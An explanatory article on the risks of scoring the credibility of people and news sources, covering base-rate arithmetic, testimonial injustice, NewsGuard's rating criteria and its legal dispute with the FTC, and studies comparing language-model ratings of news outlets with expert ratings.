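# Risks of AI Systems That Score the Credibility of People and Sources

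## What a credibility score is and how it can be wrong

A credibility score is a number, grade or label that expresses how much a person, account or source deserves trust. Lenders have long used such scores to choose borrowers. Software now also scores news sites, social media accounts, informants and witnesses. Chatbots do something similar whenever they repeat one web page and pass over another. The results affect who gets a loan, which articles readers see and whose report an official takes seriously.

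*TweetCred* (2014), an early example, was a browser extension that rated the credibility of Twitter posts in real time. Of the 67 users who answered a survey, 81% said they might like to use it daily. A recurring complaint was that it gave low scores even to posts from close contacts whom users trusted fully. Either the software or the users may have been wrong about those contacts, and no later event would show which. Much of the trouble with credibility scores comes from this difficulty in checking them.

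### What receives a score

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 research papers and describes the usual method, which has two steps. A program first detects credibility signals, which are small pieces of evidence such as a logical fallacy in the text or a detail of the author's profile. An algorithm then combines the signals into one number or label. No standard scale exists, so there is no fixed way to compare a 60 from one program with a "medium" from another.

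A credibility score can apply to a claim, a publisher, an account or a person. A claim's truth does not depend on who makes it, and a low score may mean only that readers have little reason to believe the claim, not that it is false. A publisher's score, such as NewsGuard's rating of a news site, summarizes a large body of work, so a good score is only weak evidence that any one story is accurate. An account may be run by a person, a company or a program, and its score often reflects whether the account is what it appears to be, not whether its posts are true. A person's score can affect their income or liberty, and a borrower or witness cannot escape a bad score the way an account holder can, by opening a new account.

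Scores for one of these targets are also applied to another. Srba and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers who judge a post credible treat its author and topic as credible too. When the same inference is made from a post judged not credible, an honest person who shares one false story gets the same score as a liar.

### Explicit scores and implicit weighting

An explicit score is written down, and one party passes it to another. For example, the credit score that a German lender obtains from the credit bureau SCHUFA has a value, a date and a named issuer, and an applicant can at least ask about it.

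Implicit weighting is the trust that a model gives a source in practice, without stating a score, so it can be seen only in the model's choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured it in twelve language models from six providers. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked the model which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would favour each outlet about equally often, once the order of presentation was controlled for. Several models instead favoured particular outlets strongly and predictably. The researchers also asked the models to rank the outlets, and some models' rankings matched their choices much better than others' did. Asking a chatbot which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to learn its implicit weighting.

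### Checking against outcomes or against other people

Some scores are outcome-checked, meaning that they make a prediction that later events confirm or refute. A lender, for example, can compare old credit scores with records of which borrowers repaid and which defaulted. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses creditworthiness as its example of a measure that anyone can test by how well it predicts default. It treats the "toxicity" of a comment differently, because the labelling procedure determines what the word means in practice.

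Most ratings of news resemble the toxicity case, because no later event shows whether an outlet was "reliable". Fact-checkers can test individual stories, but someone must still choose which stories to test and decide how much a careless error counts compared with a deliberate one. A model's score for an outlet therefore has to be checked against a reference rating, a human judgment used in place of an outcome. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides terms for both kinds of check. Checking scores against outcomes tests predictive validity, which is whether a measure predicts something observable. Comparing them with other ratings tests convergent validity, which is whether the measure correlates with other measurements of the same thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these terms to language models used as judges.

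Convergent evidence is weaker, because two raters can agree and both be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult multiple-choice questions and found that both companies' models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The sample was small and the comparison exploratory. The shared mistakes could be identified because the questions had an answer key, which ratings of an outlet's reliability lack.

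Checking a score against outcomes can miss errors because some outcomes are never observed, which is known as the selective labels problem. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If a score wrongly rejects a whole class of good borrowers, the repayment records will not show the mistake. Repayment is also an imperfect measure of trustworthiness, since an honest borrower who loses a job may default.

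### False positives, thresholds, calibration and coverage

A false positive is a trustworthy person or source that a system marks as untrustworthy, while a miss is an untrustworthy one that it fails to mark. The errors a system makes depend partly on its threshold, the score at which treatment changes, for instance from approval to refusal. A stricter threshold catches more untrustworthy people and sources but also harms more trustworthy ones. Any threshold can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in treatment, so one applicant may get a loan while another who scored a single point lower is refused.

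A system that gives scores as probabilities is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance turn out as predicted. Calibration is desirable but easy to overrate. Suppose 1% of accounts are deceptive and a program gives every account a 1% chance of being deceptive. The program is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish deceptive accounts from honest ones. Calibration also does not protect individuals. If a lender refuses everyone with a well-calibrated 10% risk of default, about nine in ten of those refused would have repaid. For a news rating, calibration can only mean agreement with the reference rating, so a score may match its raters closely and reproduce all their biases.

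Coverage is the share of cases for which a system gives a score. In 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) corrected its widely cited estimate of how many adults had no credit record in 2010. The correction roughly halved that estimate and raised the estimate of adults whose records were too thin or too old to score by nearly the same number of people. AFSA's *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), a summary from a lenders' trade association, gives updated figures for December 2020: 87.5% of adults had a score, 9.8% had a record but no score, and 2.7% had no record. A missing score usually has consequences, because a lender that requires one will treat its absence much like a low score.

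### The base rate

The base rate, the share of untrustworthy cases in the whole population being scored, strongly affects how often an accusation is right. Suppose 1% of one million accounts are deceptive, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 deceptive accounts and 49,500 others, so only about 15% of its accusations would be right.

The classifier flags 9,000 of the 10,000 deceptive accounts and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged accounts are deceptive, and the other 85% belong to honest users.

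The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, gives the precision of a classifier, the proportion of its flags that are right. With base rate p, hit rate h (the share of bad cases caught) and false positive rate f:

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, the second term is large because most accounts are honest, and even a modest f produces more wrong flags than right ones. The table keeps the classifier and the number of accounts (one million) fixed and changes only the base rate.

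| Deceptive accounts in the population | Deceptive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Reading "catches 90% of deceptive accounts" as "90% of flagged accounts are deceptive" is a form of the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on this fallacy. High overall accuracy doesn't show that most flags are correct either. The classifier in the example is right about 95% of all accounts, but a program that flagged no one would be right about 99%.

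Test sets often hide the problem because they contain a far higher share of bad cases than real life does. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested four detectors of phishing sites, web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Phishing pages made up 46% of its main test set. When the researchers lowered that share in five steps, from 5% to 0.05%, every detector performed worse.

Base rates on real platforms are hard to determine. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts were about 4% of the people using Facebook daily in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, but it also counts personal profiles created for pets or businesses as fake, so the share meant to deceive anyone must be lower. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement actions on Facebook at around 91%, so by the company's own count roughly one action in eleven was a mistake.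 The classifier in the worked example above flags fifty honest accounts in a thousand. To reach 91% precision while still catching 90% of the deceptive accounts, it would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand.

### Testimonial injustice

The arithmetic counts all false positives equally. In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a reason to treat some as worse. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to believe her less than she deserves. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with the left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely think he is guilty because prejudice has shaped how they perceive him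 as a speaker. Besides reaching the wrong verdict, they wrong him as someone capable of knowing and telling the truth.

Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice is narrow and excludes innocent mistakes. A scholar might look up a stranger online, find him listed under medicine, and so discount his views on ethics. If the stranger is actually an ethicist, he has received too little credibility but has not suffered testimonial injustice. By that standard, a false positive caused by random noise is an error but not a testimonial injustice. Fricker's central cases are prejudices that "track" a person through work, schooling, courts and politics, so that disbelief in one area goes with disadvantage in the others.

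It is less clear whether software can commit this wrong, since Fricker attributes the fault to the hearer's prejudice and a classifier has no ill will toward anyone. One answer concerns the people who read the score. In an argument reported in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023), the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi points to US programmes that predict a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Clinicians often take the prediction as a sign of the patient's honesty, so a biased score can make them disbelieve a truthful patient. Another answer comes from Anderson (2012), who argues in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* that the institutions that gather and assess testimony, as well as individuals, can be just or unjust.

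In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) quantify the idea as the gap between a speaker's actual reliability and the credibility assigned to her. They argue that such gaps can persist in a system that passes the standard fairness tests. But computing the gap requires knowing how reliable the speaker is, and nobody knows this for most witnesses and news outlets. In *Privilege Under Review*, the philosopher Patrik Hummel (2026) raises a related doubt about warnings of epistemic injustice in medical AI. He thinks they need evidence that the injustice is present and that it makes the system's effects undesirable.

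Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) provide such evidence in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* by fixing the speaker's reliability in advance. In their game, a language model must work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, partly from the report of another participant who tells the truth 80% of the time. The model is not given that figure and has to estimate it. An estimate of exactly 50% gives the report no weight. The researchers varied only the description of the participant, across ten model configurations and 6,600 sessions.

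The gap was widest for a small OpenAI model set to reason at length, which gave the report no weight in 46% of sessions when the participant was described as Black and in 9% when the participant was described as white. When it did make an estimate, the estimate was slightly higher for the Black participant, at 0.85 against 0.81. An auditor who looked only at those estimates would find a small bias in favour of Black participants and miss the large bias against them in which reports the model disregarded. This bias also fits Fricker's definition badly, since Arnold and colleagues trace it to training meant to prevent prejudice. The pattern was far from universal. Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and a larger OpenAI model discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often.

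Telling one of the models to ignore the description made the results worse, because it then discarded most reports from every group. Feedback on outcomes helped. The researchers scored the estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each one whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations they tried. This remedy is unavailable where a score can be checked only against a reference rating.

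### One judgment applied to millions

A model's error recurs wherever anyone uses the model, unlike a juror's prejudice, which affects only the trials he sits on. Suppose ten institutions screen the same honest people, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, each person has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful flag and practically no chance of ten. If all ten use the same model and the same threshold, 95% of people are never flagged and 5% are flagged everywhere. The total number of wrongful flags is the same, but in a population of a million they all fall on the same 50,000 people. A shared score can therefore disadvantage the same people across many institutions, as the social prejudices that Fricker calls "tracking" do, even when those people have nothing in common except a quirk in their data.

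In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that such worries are overstated. They say that when the number of places is fixed, as with jobs, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many people are, because an employer who can't hire the top candidate hires the next one. They accept that a fixed threshold would change the result, but reply that in hiring, this assumes that extra jobs appear when firms use different algorithms.

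In practice, credibility is often judged against a threshold. No quota limits how many accounts a platform may treat as honest or how many witnesses an investigator may believe, and Fricker herself remarks that credibility is not generally a finite good. Hedden and Raghavan's reply is stronger for ranked feeds, where attention is scarce. Quaresmini and colleagues observe that unearned credibility for one user can push another user out of view there.

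Switching to a second supplier may restore less independence than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems that share training data reliably concentrate bad outcomes on the same individuals.

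Hedden and Raghavan point out that uniformity may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because every outcome traces back to a single algorithm. Whether this helps a person with a wrong score depends on contestability, the practical ability to learn of a score, challenge it and have it corrected. Unlike Robinson, who knew who had disbelieved him, that person may not know they were scored.

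## NewsGuard's ratings of news sites

NewsGuard is a New York company that rates the reliability of online news sources. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded it in 2018. By early 2026 it had rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Publishers that NewsGuard rates can see their score, the reasons for it and the names of the journalists who wrote the rating.

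Software relies on ratings that NewsGuard's human analysts make. Researchers use the ratings as a reference when testing language models, and technology companies license them. An analyst's error can therefore spread to systems the analyst never sees.

### How a site gets its score

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria worth 100 points in total.

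| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
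| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people rate thousands of sites. A site also gets the points for a criterion that does not apply to it, such as labeling advertisements when it has none. Satire sites get a description but no score, as do platforms that mainly host unvetted user posts.

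NewsGuard's main threshold is 60 points. It calls a site with 60 to 74 points "credible with exceptions" and describes lower-scoring sites as unreliable. Its browser extension used to show only a green mark for scores of 60 and above and a red mark for lower scores. It now shows the score itself, a change that NewsGuard's *Note to Users* presents as more nuanced.

All-or-nothing points can produce odd results near the threshold. A small site might publish nothing false but issue no corrections, mix news with opinion and not name its owner, editor or writers. It would lose 42.5 points and score 57.5, which counts as unreliable. A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, would score exactly 60 and count as credible. The second case is probably rare, because a site that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected can also fail the corrections criterion.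 The first is easier to imagine, because NewsGuard generally looks for at least one published correction a year, which can penalize a small outlet that had nothing to correct.

An analyst trained in journalism checks the site and drafts a "Nutrition Label", which explains each judgment and gives evidence. If the site may fail any criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment before publication and includes any relevant reply in the label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the label. A publisher that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard posts online and links to from the label. But NewsGuard itself decides whether to change the score.

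A site that changes its practices can earn a higher score at a later review. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 websites that have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some improvements take little effort, such as properly disclosing the site's owner, editor and writers, which can add 17.5 points without making its reporting any more accurate. NewsGuard also acknowledges a weakness in the criterion on naming writers, because a highly professional site that withholds names when its journalists are in danger gets 95 instead of 100.

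NewsGuard aims to review every rating at least once a year. It says it has about 50 journalists working as analysts, so each would have to review about 250 websites a year, or roughly one every working day, to cover the websites alone. At that pace, most reviews can sample only a small part of what a large site publishes.

### From label to chatbot

NewsGuard charges publishers nothing and earns its money from subscriptions and licences. Its licensees include technology platforms, AI companies, advertising companies and researchers. Microsoft, for example, built the ratings into Search Coach, a search tool for students. Advertisers use the ratings to keep their brands off sites that might embarrass them. They buy most online advertising space through software, and NewsGuard cites an industry estimate that an average campaign bought this way runs on 44,000 websites, too many for an agency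 to check by hand.

In June 2026 the company launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers questions about the news using only sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable, 12,000 by its count (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard says the chatbot excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign power, or scores below 60. The rule on false claims would exclude the site in the earlier example, which publishes falsehoods but still reaches 60. The chatbot also consults a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that the company's journalists have debunked.

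NewsGuard promotes the service with its own audits, in which the 11 leading chatbots spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. Those audits concern claims that NewsGuard had already debunked, so the error rate for ordinary news questions could be quite different.

The threshold restricts users more in the chatbot than in the browser extension. Someone using the extension sees a low score and can still open the page, whereas a NewsGuard AI user gets no answers from that page. Users do choose the service knowing that it filters sources, and they can look elsewhere.

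The chatbot also ties the company's income to publishers that it rates. NewsGuard splits revenue equally with the publishers whose work the chatbot cites, and some marketing partners receive half of the $6 monthly fee from subscribers they bring in. The company has long called charging publishers a significant conflict of interest. Here NewsGuard pays the publishers, but if a partner's rating fell below 60, the partner would lose its place in the chatbot and NewsGuard could lose a source of subscribers. Stelter reports in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* that Brill told CNN only two sources had asked to opt out.

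### How far expert raters agree

The main way to check a NewsGuard score is to compare it with other experts' ratings. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 sites. The sets came from NewsGuard, the websites Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, a panel of eight professional fact-checkers, a compilation by Lasser and others of earlier lists, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources.

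Lin and colleagues converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair of sets. A correlation of 1 means that two sets have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which they describe as substantial agreement. They could compare only sites that both raters in a pair had covered, which numbered 1,691 for NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check but just 44 for NewsGuard and the fact-checkers.

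Some of the researchers' example ratings show where the agreement is strong and where it fails. NewsGuard's column has gaps because the company allowed the researchers to publish only five of its scores.

| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Lasser's compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
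| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Newsmax | – | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

All five raters put the New York Times well above Fox News. They disagree much more about Common Dreams, a progressive site, which the fact-checkers placed below Newsmax and the other three placed above it. The correlation between raters can be high despite such disagreements, because much of it comes from easy cases at the two ends of the scale, such as Reuters and the health-hoax site Natural News. The hard cases tend to be in the middle, where the threshold also is.

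The raters also use different scales. Researchers often treat a site as unreliable if its NewsGuard score is below 60. Lin and colleagues found that the same cut-off would classify as unreliable 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated. Part of this difference comes from the choice of sites, since the fact-checkers' list of 60 deliberately included many fake and highly partisan ones.

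The six sets are also less independent than they look. The Iffy index consists of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check gave low credibility ratings, and Lasser's compilation draws on lists by other media and fact-checking organizations. Lin and colleagues then combined the sets into a single rating for every site, using a statistical model to fill in the many missing scores. They tried several versions of the model and kept the one whose filled-in scores correlated best across raters. This choice makes the raters seem to agree more in the completed data, so the original correlations are better evidence of agreement.

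Given those correlations, NewsGuard's ratings probably don't just reflect one company's arbitrary judgments. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score.

### The fight over bias and advertising

Publishers on the left and the right have attacked the ratings NewsGuard gave them. Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued NewsGuard in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025. NewsGuard quotes the judge as holding that the disputed statements were "non-actionable expressions of opinion".

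NewsGuard says that Newsmax, a conservative television and online news company, began accusing it of bias against conservatives in 2022 and then lobbied for a congressional investigation of NewsGuard. NewsGuard attributes the campaign to Newsmax's low scores, which put Newsmax at a disadvantage in competing with conservative rivals for the same advertisers.

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He later said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. He became the agency's chairman in January 2025.

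NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that it rates Fox News above MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos. As a partial check, the combined rating by Lin and colleagues, which leaves out NewsGuard's scores, also puts the Daily Caller (0.47) above Daily Kos (0.41), but it puts MSNBC (0.59) above Fox News (0.53). On that pair, NewsGuard rated the conservative outlet more favourably than the other raters did, although its comparison is about two years more recent. Ad Fontes, which has analysts from the left, right and centre rate each article, also placed Newsmax below Fox News, so Newsmax's low standing is not unique to NewsGuard. These comparisons weaken the charge of bias, but they cover too few of NewsGuard's thousands of ratings to settle it.

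On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, an order for records that works much like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered ratings, methods, finances, customers and correspondence back to 2018. Ferguson later explained in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on a boycott, and that the FTC wanted to know whether advertisers and ad agencies had agreed to use lists of "unsafe" sites to withhold advertising. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with demands still outstanding.

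The theory depends on an agreement. If many agencies independently consulted the same ratings, a site with a low score could lose advertising from all of them without collusion. This would still be a serious loss for a site with a wrong score, similar to the repeated rejections that a shared algorithm can cause. NewsGuard disputes that it has such influence and puts its share of the market for advertisers' brand-safety tools below 0.1%.

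While NewsGuard was handing over documents, the FTC was reviewing the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. In June 2025 it proposed to approve the deal if Omnicom stopped steering advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that the wording would still allow Omnicom to use NewsGuard, and asked for a ban on "biased rating organizations". The final order, in September, extended the definition of viewpoints to cover "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

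NewsGuard calls the result a government blacklist and says only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for such a change. Ferguson says the new wording made the remedy more effective and applies to any similar rating service. He also cites comments that found the first version too weak, including one from the British broadcaster GB News. When the FTC (2025) announced the order, it said Omnicom may still follow the "express and individualized direction" of a client. An advertiser can therefore ask for NewsGuard's ratings, but the agency cannot apply them by default. The restriction also applies when Omnicom acts alone, so it goes further than a ban on collusion.

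NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, 2026. It argued that the demand and the merger condition punished it for protected speech and that the demand was an unreasonable search. It said that one long-standing client had declined to renew and that its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services.

A month later, Ferguson rejected NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand. He wrote that every investigation imposes costs, that the company had not changed what it published, and that selling ratings under private licences was ordinary commerce, not journalism. But another judge in the same court had already blocked a demand issued to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, in the same investigation. The judge found "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC appealed.

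In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms it called materially identical to Omnicom's. Eight states joined the settlement, according to Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), an article sharply critical of the agency. The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records and told the court that the settlement had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse by closing more agencies to NewsGuard's ratings.

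Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. NewsGuard's lawyer said the judge refused because the company had not proved irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The judge allowed NewsGuard to ask again, but the company appealed at once.

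The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case in October 2026. Its judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling.

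## Language models asked to rate news outlets

NewsGuard's analysts have about one working day for each website. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can score a site in seconds, including sites that no analyst has visited. Several research groups have asked models to score news outlets and compared the scores with expert ratings. Nearly all the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

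### Scoring a site from its name

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, ran the largest of these tests. The February 2025 version of their paper covers nine models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024. Their sample was the 7,523 sites that appear in both the combined expert rating by Lin and colleagues and a ranking of the web's most popular sites.

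For each site, the model received only the domain name, such as reuters.com, and no articles, so the test measures what it had retained from its training text. It was told to give a rating from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high credibility) with a short explanation, or −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. All nine models rated Reuters above 0.9.

Every model answered −1, giving no score, more often for less popular sites. Within each company's range, the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones. Only 3,077 sites, or 41%, received a score from all nine models.

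Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 randomly chosen sites by hand and found that smaller models generally made more errors. Meta's Llama models rated more sites than the others but also had relatively high error rates, so a model that answers more often is not necessarily more accurate. Models sometimes rated sites they had failed to identify, and sometimes confused one organization with another. The address aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five of the nine models misidentified it as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org, and rated it on that group's reputation.

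New sites present the same difficulty, because a model can't have read about an outlet created after the model's training ended. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks a model questions about an outlet, modelled on fact-checkers' criteria, and predicts a rating from the answers. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tests an adapted version of this method on 300 sites. The adapted version graded the sites' factual reporting correctly about 85% of the time, but most of its errors were on 30 newly created sites.

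### Why agreement between models proves little

Yang and Menczer compared raters with Spearman's rank correlation. This measure puts the sites in order from best to worst according to each rater and compares their positions instead of their scores. A result of 1 means that two raters produce the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. For n sites without ties, where d is the difference between a site's two positions:

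ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five sites.

| Site | Position according to experts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The two models' ratings correlate at 0.9 with each other, but at only 0.6 and 0.5 with the experts' ratings. Both models rate site A too low and reverse the order of D and E. Someone who saw only the models' ratings might take their agreement as evidence that the ratings are correct, although it comes partly from shared mistakes.

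The real results look similar. The nine models correlated with each other at 0.79 on average, but with the experts at only 0.50, and no model did better than 0.55 on the sites that all nine had rated. If two models each correlated with the experts at 0.50 and had nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at only about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The models' ratings must therefore share a good deal that the experts' ratings do not contain.

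Some of this may be correct information that the experts missed. Expert ratings are an imperfect reference, since raters also disagree with each other about some sites. Another source may be the models' training text. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarize descriptions of outlets found in that text, much of which is probably the same for every company. If so, a second model adds little independent evidence. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could manipulate the scores by filling the web with fake reviews of news sites.

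Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A model that scored every site 0.3 too low would still rank them correctly and get a perfect correlation of 1, but many good sites would fall below a fixed threshold.

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) report much higher agreement with experts. They tested three freely downloadable models (Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral's Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) on 27 American and 20 German outlets. They sent 22,560 prompts, varying the language and wording and repeating each prompt ten times. Language and wording made little difference to accuracy. The models' credibility ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

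The choice of outlets may explain part of the difference from Yang and Menczer's 0.50. Wenzel Neves and colleagues needed outlets that appeared in opinion surveys, which excluded most obscure sites. But Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its score, so popularity may not be the whole explanation.

The models' training data may also have included existing ratings of the outlets. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a company that rates media bias, in 1.8% of its explanations. Llama did so in 0.04%, and Mixtral never did. A model can use a rating without naming its source, so these figures don't show how often the models relied on one. Wenzel Neves and colleagues acknowledge that memorized ratings may partly explain the high agreement.

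Agreement is also hard to interpret when the reference is weak. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) repeated the test with nine models on 20 of the country's most popular outlets. Its average correlations resemble Yang and Menczer's, at 0.72 between models and 0.45 between models and experts. But the experts were 32 survey respondents from journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29, who gave every outlet at least 0.60 and two a perfect 1.0. When a reference rates outlets so similarly, small differences of opinion can change their order and lower the correlation.

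### Scoring a site from its homepage

A domain name gives a model little information about a news site, so Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Each model had to label each site reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either term.

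Each model matched NewsGuard's rating for between 85 and 97% of the unreliable sites, but some did much worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini marked 32% of the reliable sites (about 380) as unreliable, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick marked 35%. Both also marked as unreliable about three-quarters of the sites in Media Bias/Fact Check's medium category.

Nearly half the sites in the sample were unreliable, so a model's flags might be less dependable in a collection with fewer unreliable sites. Suppose a model flagged 97% of unreliable sites, the best rate in the study, and wrongly flagged 32% of reliable ones, as GPT-4o mini did. About 74% of the sites it flagged in this sample would be unreliable. If only one site in ten were unreliable, that share would fall to about 25%.

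The models had incomplete evidence, because a homepage shows little about how an outlet corrects errors or who funds it, both of which NewsGuard checks. Loru and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the models rated reliable sites harshly.

Removing the homepage text also lowered the models' scores only modestly. When the researchers gave the models only the web address, Gemini's F1 score (which combines precision and hit rate into a number between 0 and 1) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and the OpenAI model's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Both models may therefore have relied heavily on what they had already learned about the outlets, even when they had the homepage text.

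Loru and colleagues asked the models to list the words on each page that had determined the verdict. "Local news" often appeared in the lists for sites rated reliable, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" in the lists for sites rated unreliable. When the models instead listed words that summarized each page, the lists for the two groups of sites were much more alike. The researchers conclude that the models respond more to wording and learned associations than to explicit standards.

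This evidence is indirect, because a model writes its keywords along with its verdict, and the keywords may not be what produced the verdict. Khan and colleagues found that some models' stated rankings of outlets don't match their choices, which is a reason for caution. Some associations are also reasonable, since a site that constantly warns of the "deep state" may well be unreliable. Treating names like Trump and Biden as signs of unreliability is more troubling, because any outlet that covers American politics has to print those names.

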